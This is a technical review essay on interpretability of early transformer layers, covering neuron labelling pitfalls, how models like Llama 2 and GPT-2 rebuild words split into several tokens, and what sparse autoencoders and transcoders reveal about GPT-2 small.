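Researchers often label a neuron by looking at the texts that activate it most, but these can be misleading. For neuron 111 in the smallest Pythia model, 16 of the top 20 examples in 10 billion tokens of training text were the token "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at these would think the neuron detects one rare German word and miss that it also responds to "prime factors".

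The error can be large. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on one rare phrase, which occurs 30 times in a sample, and 3 on fifty other phrases, which together occur 150,000 times. The top 20 examples would all contain the rare phrase, even though it accounts for only 0.02% of the activations.

Recent models have the same problem. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split a neuron's weights into several directions, each related to a small group of tokens, and used these to describe the neuron. In Llama-3.1-8B, they compared their descriptions with ones that an automatic method wrote from the strongest examples and then refined. A language model judged which description better explained a given activation. On examples ranked 100 to 500, the descriptions from the weights won 63% to 69% of the comparisons. The neurons tested were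 in layers 12, 18 and 22, but the problem is not specific to deeper layers.

Probes can also mislead because the phrase is much more common in the test data than in real text. Suppose a neuron fires on 95% of the cases of "social security" and on 1% of everything else. In a dataset where a fifth of the texts contain the phrase, its precision is 96%. If the phrase occurs once in 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, only about one in a thousand of the neuron's activations is on the phrase. Gurnee and colleagues found a real case when they looked for neurons that detect titles of scientific papers. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95, but titles caused less than half of its activations, and section headings caused the rest.

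### Whether the model uses these neurons

A neuron that perfectly detects a word or phrase may still do nothing useful, because its output could be too small to matter or later layers could get the same information from somewhere else. None of the four studies tested this by removing such neurons from the early layers.

| Study | Models | Neurons fire on it | Neurons identify it | Model uses them |
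|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | SoLU models | Yes, for words and phrases | Not established | Not tested |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Pythia | Yes, for 21 phrases | Yes, in small sets | Not tested for phrases |
| Voita and colleagues | OPT | Yes, for tokens and trigrams | Yes, often as small groups of tokens or trigrams | Indirect evidence from output weights |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Retrained GPT-2 | Yes, for single tokens | Approximately | Not tested for these neurons |

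Two of the studies intervened on other kinds of neurons. In the smallest Pythia model, setting one neuron for French text to zero raised the loss on French by 8% on average. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing a similar neuron raised it by only 0.2%. Removing single neurons that seemed to encode facts about people, such as their occupation, had very little effect. The GPT-2 study intervened on neurons that control the model's confidence or switch attention heads off, but not on unigram neurons.

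To test whether GPT-2 small uses its detectors for "social security", one could find the neurons that identify the phrase, replace their outputs at "_security" with their average on phrases like "national security", and measure the loss on the words that follow. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would give a baseline. If the model uses the detectors, the loss should rise much more than in the baseline after "social security" and hardly at all after other phrases.

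A small effect would be hard to interpret, though. The fiftieth-best neuron in Pythia-1B still recognised the phrases well, and many unigram neurons in GPT-2 have near duplicates. Later attention heads can also attend directly to "_social". Showing that the model depends on these neurons might require removing dozens at once, and those neurons would also help recognise many other phrases.

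## How many layers it takes to rebuild a word

Finding where the model finishes rebuilding a word requires a standard for what the finished word looks like inside the model, because a neuron that fires on "sapiens" doesn't show that the process is complete. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter got this standard by splitting words that are normally a single token.

Busigin and Pinter studied Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta, most closely. It has a single token for "table", but it can also process the word as two tokens, "_ta" and "ble". If the model rebuilds the word, its vector at "ble" should be close to the vector it computes for the single token. They call the cosine similarity between these two vectors canonicity, and measure it in the second-to-last layer.

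Canonicity is a fairly good guide to whether the model makes the same top prediction after a split word as after the intact one. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the two predictions matched 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. A split that follows the grammar of a word can be harder to undo than one that ignores it. For example, the model recovers "advanced" from "_ad" and "vanced", but not from "_advance" and "d". After the second split it predicts "raft" or "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

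### What attention and the MLP contribute

Busigin and Pinter then paired successful splits with failed ones that share a token. "_po|or" (canonicity 0.91) and "_err|or" (0.48) share their last token, so any difference between the two runs at "or" must come through attention. "_fo|lder" (0.94) and "_fo|od" (0.51) share their first token, so attention brings nearly the same information to the last token in both. They used over 6,000 pairs of each kind.

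For each pair, they copied one component's output at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. If the "error" run then ends with a vector like that of "_poor", the copied output carried the missing information. The score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

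Here $c$ is the similarity to the intact form of the successful word. For pairs that differ in the first token, $c$ averaged 0.44 in the failed runs and 0.91 in the successful ones. Patching the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer) raised the failed runs' average to 0.69, closing 53% of the gap. No other single component had as large an effect on these pairs.

For pairs that differ in the second token, the same patch closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the layer-1 MLP closed 53%. Attention therefore moves information about the first token to the second token's position, where the MLP combines it with the second token. The hypothetical "sapiens" neuron in GPT-2 small would depend on the same two steps.

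Two controls support the attention result. Copying the attention output from an unrelated word closed 8% of the gap. Busigin and Pinter also tried pairs of ordinary phrases, such as "the cat" and "a cat", which contain no word to rebuild. On a measure that works for both cases, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for phrases and 50.8% for split words.

The MLP result is a little harder to interpret. Part of the difference between the layer-1 MLP's outputs at "lder" and "od" may come from re-encoding the current token, not from combining it with earlier tokens. Copying the "lder" output would then move the run towards "folder" simply because few words end in "lder".

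Three of the 32 heads in layer 1 together account for 39 of the 53 percentage points, but the vectors they write have an average cosine of only 0.053 with the embedding of the intact word. These heads don't write the finished word into the residual stream, so later steps have to do most of the assembly.

Setting the layer-1 MLP's output at the last token to zero lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, and doing the same to the layer-0 MLP had a similar effect. In Llama 2-7B, the last token has received no useful information from the first token by layer 0, so the layer-0 MLP can't be combining the tokens. It is presumably preparing the current token for later layers, as the extended-embedding claim predicts.

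### Does the MLP look words up?

MLP layers can be viewed as storing pairs of keys and values, where an input that matches a key retrieves its value. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to detokenization. In this account, attention first gathers a word's pieces at its last token, and the MLP layers then retrieve the word from an internal lexicon.

Busigin and Pinter tested this by multiplying the layer-1 MLP's output at the last token by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.95 at $\alpha = 1$, then declined. They found no threshold or step and concluded that the MLP transforms its input continuously rather than retrieving a discrete entry.

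This conclusion doesn't follow, because the factor applies only after the MLP has produced its output. Suppose the MLP really does retrieve a stored vector $v$ and adds it to a stream $r$ that is equally long and perpendicular to it. The similarity between the scaled result and the normal one is

$$\cos(r + \alpha v,\; r + v) = \frac{1 + \alpha}{\sqrt{2(1 + \alpha^2)}}$$

| $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
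|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The curve rises smoothly and then declines, much as in the experiment, even though the retrieval was all-or-nothing. The experiment does suggest that later layers have no sharp threshold for responding to the word. Testing the MLP itself would require scaling its attention input and checking whether its output jumps.

The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. Kaplan and colleagues describe their lexicon as "soft", meaning the model combines several vectors to form a word and may store the same word in several layers. Many neurons that each respond partially would fit both accounts.

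Kaplan and colleagues have fairly strong evidence that MLP layers matter. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", then removed the MLP outputs at the suffix that most resembled the whole word. This affected only about 5% of layers, but they could then recover only 18% of words, down from 85%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect.

That test is slightly circular, since they removed the outputs they had identified as the word using their own measure. They avoided this problem in a second test, where the model had to name the capital of a country whose name they had split in two. Accuracy fell from 88% to 41% when they removed the outputs resembling the country's name, and to 74% when they removed random ones.

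### Words in three or more pieces

For two-token words in Llama 2-7B, the whole residual stream at the last token closes 80% of the gap by layer 2. With three tokens this takes until layer 5, and with six until layer 6. (These are again ordinary words that Busigin and Pinter split artificially, in pairs that differ only in the first token.)

The tokens in between help pass the information along. In five-token words, each middle position matters for only two or three layers, starting about one layer later for each step towards the end of the word. Corrupting a single middle position does little harm because the others partly compensate. Corrupting all of them at once lowers canonicity at the last token by up to 21%.

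The distance between tokens seems to matter as well as the length of the word. When only the middle token of a three-token word differs, the model needs until layer 3, rather than layer 5, to rebuild the word. A long word therefore takes more layers partly because its first token is further from its last.

### Position encoding and depth

Busigin and Pinter repeated the experiment on twelve models from eight families. Attention and the MLP divided the work the same way in every model, but the number of layers needed to rebuild a word varied a lot and was related to how the model represents position.

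GPT-2 uses learned absolute position vectors. Most newer models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position. The attention score between two tokens then depends on how far apart they are, so a head can easily learn to look one token back from anywhere in a text. A third method, ALiBi, lowers the score in proportion to the distance between the tokens.

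The table shows eight of the twelve models. Its last three columns give the first layer after which the vector at the last token has closed at least 80% of the gap.

| Model | Layers | Positions | Gap closed by layer 1 (two tokens) | Two tokens | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 28 | Rotary | 82.8% | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2-7B | 32 | Rotary | 60.5% | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | Rotary | 74.0% | 3 | 5 | 6 |
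| BLOOM-7B1 | 30 | ALiBi | 51.0% | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 24 | Learned | 4.0% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| OPT-1.3B | 24 | Learned | 25.8% | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | Learned | 2.3% | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | Learned | 2.3% | 7 | 14 | 17 |

In Busigin and Pinter's summary, rotary models take 1 to 5 layers to rebuild a word, and models with learned positions take 5 to 10. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Pythia-410M is the smallest of the twelve models and needs only the layers up to layer 3. The tokenizer doesn't explain it either, because GPT-J and GPT-2 use the same one.

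Still, the five models with learned positions come from only three families, which may have other things in common. For example, GPT-2 and OPT both have tied embeddings, while Pythia, GPT-J and Llama 2 don't. Gemma-2-2B has rotary positions and a tied embedding, and it reaches 80% by layer 2. This suggests that position encoding matters more than tying, although the evidence comes from only one model.

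The proposed explanation is that a model with learned positions must first identify which token is one step back, and does this over several layers. Busigin and Pinter say they haven't tested this. Kamoda and colleagues found that some layer-0 heads in GPT-2 small already attend more to the last few tokens because of their positions alone, which is some evidence against the explanation. But the heads in GPT-2 small that reliably pick out exactly the previous token all come after layer 0, so the explanation could still be partly right.

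### What the larger GPT-2 models show

The twelve models in the study do not include GPT-2 small, which has a width of 768, compared with 1,024 for the narrowest model studied. Its closest relatives in the study are GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, and in both of them only 2.3% of the gap closes by the end of layer 1.

Layers 0 and 1 may still move information between the pieces. The patch replaces the vector at "or" but leaves "_err" in place before it, so heads in later layers can still read "_err" and bring in conflicting information. A low score at layer 1 means that any information that has reached "or" by then isn't enough to determine the word.

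In another experiment, Busigin and Pinter patched the vector at the first token to see how long the model keeps using it. That position stops being essential by layer 1 or 2 in rotary models, but remains essential through layers 5 to 8 in models with learned positions. The larger GPT-2 models therefore seem to use the first piece repeatedly, so a head in layer 0 could make a real but small contribution.

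The GPT-2 data are also somewhat noisier. For Llama 2-7B, the two words in a pair had to differ in canonicity by at least 0.30. Too few pairs in GPT-2 met this threshold, so it was lowered to 0.15 for GPT-2 Large and 0.20 for GPT-2 XL. When the two words differ less, a small change in the vector has a larger effect on the result.

### Other signs that a word is complete

Kaplan and colleagues also studied Llama 2-7B, but found the finished word much later than layer 2. They randomly split single-token words in Wikipedia text into two to five pieces, then checked whether the row of the input embedding table nearest to the last piece's vector was the original word. This began to work well around layer 8, and the match rate peaked at over 80% in layer 15.

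The two results are compatible because they measure different things. By layer 2, the vector contains enough information for the remaining layers to reach the right word, but it doesn't resemble the word's input embedding until the middle layers. Words of up to five pieces should also take more layers to rebuild than words of two.

For words that the tokenizer actually splits, the embedding table has no row to compare with. Kaplan and colleagues instead inserted the vector from the word's last piece into a new prompt that asks the model to repeat a word twice. If the model writes out all the original pieces, the vector must identify the word in a form the model can use. This worked for up to 64% of words, with the best results from layers 5 to 7. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked.

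Such a vector can serve as a new token embedding. Kaplan and colleagues added embeddings made from these vectors to Llama 2-7B and trained only two small adjustment matrices. On Wikipedia text, the modified model predicted the next token with 51.9% accuracy, compared with 52.2% for the original. This is good evidence that the vector at the last piece functions as a word, at least after some adjustment.

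They also trained a classifier to separate real multi-token words from nonwords made by shuffling the pieces of real ones. Its accuracy was near chance in the first layers, rose sharply between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% in layer 13. Accuracy reached only 61% when the classifier used the second-to-last piece, so the model seems to recognise the word mainly once it is complete.

To find what information is lost when a word forms, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to read the current token and its neighbours from the vector at each layer. At the last token of a name or of a word split into several tokens, the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers, both for the current token and for the ones before it. There was no such drop at other tokens, including the earlier pieces of the same name.

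Because layers only add to the residual stream, a token is lost when some layer writes a vector that cancels or outweighs the original signal. The information may also survive in a form that a linear probe can't read. If GPT-2 small does the same, the vector at "iens" would stop looking like "iens" after a few layers, and a description based on single tokens would fail there first.

To find complete words in ordinary text, Feucht and colleagues scored sequences by how much token information disappears between layer 1 and layer 9. About 45% of the sequences they recovered from Wikipedia with Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names. But the method found under 2% of all such words and names in the text. A high score may therefore indicate that a word has formed, but the method can't show where most words are finished.

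| Study | Sign of a rebuilt word | Where it appears in Llama 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Busigin and Pinter | The vector is enough to determine the word | By layer 2 for two tokens |
| Feucht and colleagues | Probes can't read the separate tokens | Between layers 1 and 9 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, natural splits | The model can repeat the word from the vector | Best at layers 5 to 7 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, artificial splits | The vector resembles the whole word's embedding | From layer 8, best at layer 15 |

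So the layer at which a single model finishes rebuilding a word ranges from 2 to 15, depending on what counts as finished. The patching result is the most relevant to how much of the network is used to join tokens, because it measures when the last position no longer depends on the earlier pieces of the word.

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that Gemma recovers randomly split words strongly in its early layers, while Qwen and Llama do so more gradually or in two stages. All three families use rotary position embeddings, so the type of position encoding can't explain every difference between models.

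### Deleting and swapping whole layers

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposed the stages-of-inference hypothesis, in which language models work in four overlapping stages. A model first joins tokens into words and names (detokenization), then builds up features of the text, then turns these into candidate predictions, and finally removes the unlikely ones.

Busigin and Pinter, Kaplan and colleagues, and Feucht and colleagues all left out GPT-2 small, but Lad and colleagues included it. They deleted each layer in turn, or swapped it with its neighbour, in four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia. The models were mostly robust, keeping 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at picking the next token. Deleting or swapping layer 0 was catastrophic in every model and made the predictions very uncertain.

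Lad and colleagues interpret layer 0 as an extension of the embedding, and place detokenization immediately after it. They argue that the rest of the network can't identify the current token without layer 0. This agrees with the experiments on MLP0, but their description of the first layer as a function of the current token only is too strong, because layer-0 heads in GPT-2 small also bring in information about neighbouring tokens and the general topic.

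We can't learn much from this result about when detokenization ends. Lad and colleagues list catastrophic sensitivity to deletion as a sign of the detokenization stage, but they explain layer 0's sensitivity by its role as an embedding. If they are right, we can infer little about joining tokens from the damage. Deleting a layer is also a form of zero ablation, so part of the damage may come from losing the constant part of the layer's output.

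Lad and colleagues' attention measurements are more useful here. Heads in early layers put most of their weight on nearby tokens, and this preference fades gradually with depth. In Pythia 2.8B, they found a head in layer 2 that attends from the last token of a four-token word to the earlier ones, most strongly to the first. These findings suggest that the rebuilding of words fades out with no clear final layer, and Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as approximate.

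In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) found a sharper boundary after layer 0 in GPT-2 Medium. Garcia copied the weights of one layer into another and measured the change in the model's predictions as a KL divergence. The divergence was 2.60 for layers 0 and 1 and below 0.10 for the other 22 pairs of adjacent layers.

The process of joining tokens into words could still continue to layer 7. Replacing one of layers 1 to 7 with its neighbour does less harm than we would expect if each layer did a separate part of that work, but neighbouring layers could be doing much the same work, each adding a little. Both experiments also average over ordinary text, where most tokens are whole words, so even serious damage to split words might hardly affect the result. Nobody seems to have separately reported the damage at the ends of split words.

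### An estimate for GPT-2 small

Kamoda and colleagues write that detokenization doesn't occur only in the first layer, but that in a model with just 12 layers, the first "may have captured the main mechanism". Results from the larger GPT-2 models suggest that the process takes more layers than that. How many more it takes in GPT-2 small depends on whether smaller models need as many layers for it as larger ones, or fewer in proportion to their depth.

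| | If GPT-2 small needs as many layers | If it needs the same share of its layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two-token words | Until layer 7 | Until layer 1 or 2 |
| Three-token words | Until layer 13 or 14, which don't exist | Until layer 3 or 4 |

GPT-2 Large and XL both take until layer 7 to rebuild a two-token word, although XL has a third more layers, so the number of layers needed doesn't just scale with depth. The same layer counts can't apply to GPT-2 small, which has too few layers to finish a three-token word at that pace. It may rebuild words in fewer steps, or less completely. A reasonable guess is that it finishes most two-token words somewhere between layers 2 and 5.

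GPT-2 could well rebuild a word in fewer layers than this when the tokenizer splits it naturally. "Sapiens" always appeared in training as "_sap" followed by "iens", so head 7 in layer 0 could learn to link the two. The tokenizer never splits "poor" into "_po" and "or", so the model had no examples of that split to learn from and has to recover the word from whatever it learned about spelling.

*Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that language models can understand splits they never saw in training, but treat them as misspellings. Models that haven't been trained to follow instructions even try to imitate the supposed mistakes, and GPT-2 is one of these models. An experiment with artificial splits may therefore partly measure how GPT-2 corrects typos.

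Kaplan and colleagues' results point in the same direction, with natural splits peaking at layers 5 to 7 and artificial ones at layer 15. However, they used a different method for each kind of split, so the comparison isn't reliable. Busigin and Pinter leave open whether their mechanism applies to natural splits, because canonicity requires a single-token version of the word.

One could avoid that requirement by using the model's predictions instead of canonicity. "Sapiens" and "Aliens" both end in the token "iens" in GPT-2 small. The experiment would copy the vector at "iens" from one word to the other after each layer, and measure how far the next-token prediction shifts toward the one for the source word. With a few thousand such pairs, this would show directly how many layers GPT-2 small needs for the words it has to rebuild. If layer 0 does most of the rebuilding, copying the vector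 right after it should shift the predictions almost completely. If the process is as gradual as in the larger models, copying should hardly change the predictions until several layers later.

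## What sparse dictionaries find in the early layers

The three Pythia neurons that together identify "social security" also fire on other phrases, and Gurnee and colleagues found them only because they were looking for that phrase. Researchers use sparse dictionaries to try to find such combinations without knowing in advance what to look for. A separate network learns a long list of features and represents each vector inside the language model as a sum of a few of them.

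### Autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector $x$ from some point in the model and tries to reproduce it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each number in $z$ is the activation of one feature. A row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines what the feature responds to, and a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the vector it adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises

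$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The second term penalises activity, so only a few of the many features fire on each token. Some dictionaries drop this term and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

An autoencoder shows what a vector contains but not how the model computed it. One feature in MLP0's output may come from hundreds of neurons, each with its own GELU. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore used transcoders, which receive an MLP's input and learn to reproduce its output:

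$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The training objective is the same, except that the error is now $\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2$. A transcoder has nearly the same form as the MLP it approximates, but its hidden layer is wider and far fewer of its units are active. The transcoders for GPT-2 small have over 23,000 features per layer, compared with 3,072 neurons in each MLP.

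Replacing all 12 MLPs with transcoders raised the loss on OpenWebText from 3.59 to 4.23. Replacing all but MLP0 and MLP11 raised it only to 4.06. Those two layers account for about 0.17 of the 0.64 increase, somewhat more than an equal share, although the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. The transcoders are a fairly rough copy of the MLPs, so their features only approximately describe what the MLPs compute.

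### Reading MLP0 from the weights

Take a transcoder feature on MLP0 with input direction $f$ and constant $b$. If we merge the fixed parts of LayerNorm into these, the feature's input before ReLU is

$$\frac{f \cdot e_t + f \cdot p_i + f \cdot a}{\sigma} + b$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer-0 attention heads and $\sigma$ is LayerNorm's divisor. Multiplying $f$ by the embedding matrix gives $f \cdot e_t$ for all 50,257 tokens at once. Dunefsky and colleagues call this list the feature's de-embedding. For one MLP0 feature, the tokens at the top are pieces of surnames, Polish ones in particular.

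The method suits MLP0 because only one attention layer comes between it and the embedding. The input to MLP8 also includes the outputs of nine attention layers and eight MLPs, so the raw embedding is much less useful for predicting when an MLP8 feature will fire.

To analyze a later feature, one can use the output vectors of the MLP0 features in place of the token embeddings. If $d_j$ is the output vector of MLP0 feature $j$, then each unit of that feature's activity raises the later feature's input by roughly $f_{\text{later}} \cdot d_j$. Dunefsky and colleagues used this to work out what activates a feature in MLP8 without looking at any text. On one input, strong contributions from the current token came through two MLP0 features whose de-embeddings both had semicolons at the top. The information that the token was a semicolon apparently reached layer 8 at least partly through MLP0's output,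 as the extended-embedding claim predicts.

They also write that features in MLP0 "tend to be single-token". This further supports the claim, but a de-embedding can make a feature look simpler than it is. For a feature like the hypothetical "sapiens" neuron, the de-embedding would have "iens" at the top and would not show that "_sap" matters.

The weights contain the missing information too. For every possible earlier token $s$, one could compute $f \cdot W_{OV}\,e_s$ using the matrix of head 7, which links the pieces of words. If a feature had "iens" at the top of its list of current tokens and "_sap" at the top of its list of earlier tokens, it would be a detokenization feature, and one could find it without running the model. Nobody seems to have published this for all the features of MLP0, so it's hard to say how many of the apparently single-token ones depend on context.

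### How well the dictionaries fit each layer

Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, trained an autoencoder on the residual stream just before each of the 12 layers, using 300 million tokens. Each autoencoder has 24,576 features, which anyone can browse on the website Neuronpedia. The autoencoder labelled "layer 0" takes only the token and position embeddings as input, so the effects of MLP0 first appear in the one labelled "layer 1".

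The last column is the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the real vectors at that point. The normal loss is about 3.3.

| Where the dictionary reads | Variance explained | Active features per token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 99.15% | 12 | 3.32 |
| After layer 0 | 98.37% | 15 | 3.33 |
| After layer 1 | 98.07% | 19 | 3.37 |
| After layer 2 | 96.97% | 26 | 3.48 |
| After layer 3 | 95.77% | 33 | 3.44 |
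| After layer 4 | 94.90% | 44 | 3.45 |
| After layer 5 | 93.90% | 50 | 3.44 |
| After layer 6 | 93.08% | 57 | 3.45 |
| After layer 7 | 92.57% | 65 | 3.45 |
| After layer 8 | 92.05% | 71 | 3.45 |
| After layer 9 | 91.12% | 54 | 3.52 |
| After layer 10 | 93.30% | 59 | 3.57 |

Early layers are easier to describe with sparse dictionaries. After layer 0, about 15 features per token are enough to keep nearly all of the model's performance. Part of the trend across layers comes from how the dictionaries were trained. Bloom used the same sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ for every layer, but the model's vectors grow with depth, so the pressure for sparsity is effectively weaker in later layers. Weaker pressure should have made the later reconstructions better, but they still got worse.

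Explaining more variance also doesn't always make a dictionary more useful. The dictionary after layer 2 explains more variance than those after layers 3 to 8, yet the model does slightly worse with it than with the others. It may leave out something that the next layers need.

Another researcher tried to reproduce the loss figures and got much worse ones for the stream after layer 0 because the texts were longer. Bloom had trained and tested the dictionaries on 128 tokens at a time, and they fail on longer texts, so the table describes only the start of a document. The cause may be GPT-2's learned position vectors, since a dictionary trained without the vectors for later positions would have no features for them.

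At the first of these points, every vector is one token embedding plus one position embedding, so a perfect dictionary with a feature for every token and every position would need two active features per vector. Bloom's dictionary uses about 12. It couldn't give each token its own feature, since only about 20,000 of its features ever fire and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Some of the shared features may represent real properties, such as a leading space or a capital letter, but the result still shows that the features a dictionary learns depend partly on its size.

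*Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) measured this effect with dictionaries of several sizes for layer 8. In the small dictionaries, each feature that responded strongly to tokens responded to a large group of them. As the dictionaries grew, features responded to a few tokens or only one. Finding a feature for "recipe" therefore doesn't show that the model has a separate unit for "recipe".

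Neuronpedia also hosts a much larger dictionary that OpenAI trained on MLP0's output alone. It has 131,072 features, more than two for every token in the vocabulary. If MLP0 were a table with one row per token, this dictionary could reproduce its output with one active feature at a time. Counting the features that don't depend on context would be one of the more direct ways to measure the extended-embedding claim, but such a count is hard to find.

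### Tokens, contexts and whole words

One of Bloom's examples from the stream before layer 2 is a feature that fires on "President" and raises the probability of presidents' first names. Another fires on "c" where the tokenizer has split a word beginning with that letter, and it can respond only to the letter and what came before it. The examples from before layer 5 are a feature for thanks and apologies and one related to *Star Wars*, and an example from before layer 10 is a feature for violence and conflict.

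These examples are hand-picked, and less selective samples give a different impression of the later layers. Dooms and Wilhelm labelled the first 21 features of Bloom's dictionary for the residual stream before layer 8. Dunefsky and colleagues did something similar for the first 30 working features of their transcoder on MLP8.

| | Stream before layer 8 | MLP8 transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| One token, or a group of similar tokens | 13 | 9 |
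| Depends on context | 6 | 20 |
| Unclear | 2 | 1 |

The samples are small and different people did the labelling, but a difference in this direction makes sense. The residual stream before layer 8 still contains the original embedding and MLP0's output, and an autoencoder has to reproduce them whether or not layer 8 uses them, while a transcoder on MLP8 only has to reproduce what MLP8 adds. Single-token features in a residual-stream dictionary are therefore weak evidence about what that layer computes.

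Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in Bloom's dictionaries mainly reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% mainly reconstruct common pairs of tokens, with some features in both groups. They found that single tokens dominate in early layers and pairs become more important later, which is consistent with attention bringing in information from earlier tokens. Many of the most common pairs are sequences like "of the", so the 70% is not an estimate of how many features represent words or names.

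They also measured how many of the last few tokens a feature needs to fire at all. A short sequence was always enough in the stream before layer 5, but some features in the stream before layer 10 needed a longer one. About 24% of the features in Bloom's layer-8 dictionary did not fire on any single token on its own, and a minority did not fire on any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens.

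Features for whole words and names exist by the middle of the model. One of the dictionaries that Dooms and Wilhelm trained for layer 8 has a feature for the full names of famous people, mostly politicians, and several features that respond to the second piece of a split word. Nobody seems to have counted such features in layers 0 to 3, where they should first appear if GPT-2 small rebuilds most two-token words by layer 5.

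The newest dictionaries for GPT-2 small have so far not helped explain the early layers, though they might. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the input of one MLP but contribute to the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. The transcoders have 49,152 features per layer, with 79 active on average, and a reported token accuracy of 59%. Goodfire applied them to the task that Hanna and colleagues had studied, completing a range of years, with 1711 as the first year. Judging by how the features are numbered, the nine that Goodfire describes in detail are all in layers 7 to 9.

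This design seems well suited to an extended embedding, because one feature in layer 0 can supply a token's identity to every later MLP. But it could also exaggerate the role of layer 0. Suppose MLP3 detects a token again, as some neurons deep inside OPT do. A cross-layer transcoder could reproduce that part of MLP3's output with a layer-0 feature, and it would look as though MLP0 had detected the token instead.

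### Giving the dictionary a table of tokens

Because so many features in existing dictionaries were tied to tokens, Dooms and Wilhelm built the tokens into the autoencoder. They added a table with one vector $w_t$ for each token, which the dictionary uses whenever $t$ is the current token:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} + w_t$$

The features then only have to represent what the table leaves out. Each row starts as half the vector that the model computes for $t$ when only a start-of-text marker comes before it, and training then adjusts the row.

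With the table, a dictionary reconstructed the stream before layer 8 equally well using about 25% fewer active features. In every layer of GPT-2 small that Dooms and Wilhelm tested, 5 to 11, training with the table reached the final quality of an ordinary dictionary 6 to 10 times sooner. Fewer than 5% of the features fired on any token by itself. Dooms and Wilhelm also scored 20 features from each of several dictionaries, without knowing which dictionary each feature came from, on a scale from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning. The average score was 1.7 without the table and 3.0 with it.

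The table also adds 50,257 vectors, so some of the gain could come from size alone. A reader of the forum version of *Tokenized SAEs* raised this, and Dooms replied that a dictionary with 6,144 features and a table beats an ordinary one with 49,152 features. The two have about as many vectors in total (56,401 and 49,152). The larger dictionary was still improving slightly faster when training stopped, so the comparison isn't final.

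How much the table explains without the features is less clear, because Dooms and Wilhelm report only the combined result. They do give a measure of how much of the single-token vector survives in each row after training:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \frac{u_t \cdot w_t}{\|u_t\|^2}$$

Here $u_t$ is the vector for $t$ alone and $n$ is the number of tokens. The value falls from about 0.6 at layer 5 to 0.5 at layer 11. The ordinary features can also reconstruct part of the token, so this value isn't a share of variance explained. It also depends on its starting value. In one example from the paper, a run may settle near 0.3 while another with a different start rises towards 0.5 and gives better results.

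The trained row most similar to the vector at the end of a 128-token text belonged to the correct last token 98% of the time at layer 5 and 88% at layer 10. With the single-token vectors $u_t$, accuracy was 77% and 35%. So the current token remains easy to identify deep in the model, but its vector in real text differs from the one it has alone. The failures might be concentrated at the ends of words and names split into several tokens, where Feucht and colleagues found that Llama models lose information about the individual tokens.

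In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, the table helped less at deeper layers. It reduced the loss added by the dictionary by 41% at layer 12, 32% at layer 16 and 22% at layer 20. These dictionaries were trained on only 70 million tokens. Unfortunately, the experiments on GPT-2 small start at layer 5. If the extended-embedding claim is right, the gain should be largest right after layer 0, and even larger on MLP0's output.

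### Do the features come from the model or the text?

Dooms and Wilhelm object that dictionaries may have features for common tokens and phrases simply because these appear often in the training text. The error term is averaged over positions, so a feature's benefit is the improvement it brings times how often it applies. A feature for a token that makes up 1% of the text reduces the average error as much as one that improves the fit 10,000 times more on a pattern that occurs once in a million tokens. They found that about 2,000 short sequences are potentially over a million times as common as others. In Bloom's dictionaries, the reconstruction error was lower for more frequent tokens at layers 5, 8 and 11.

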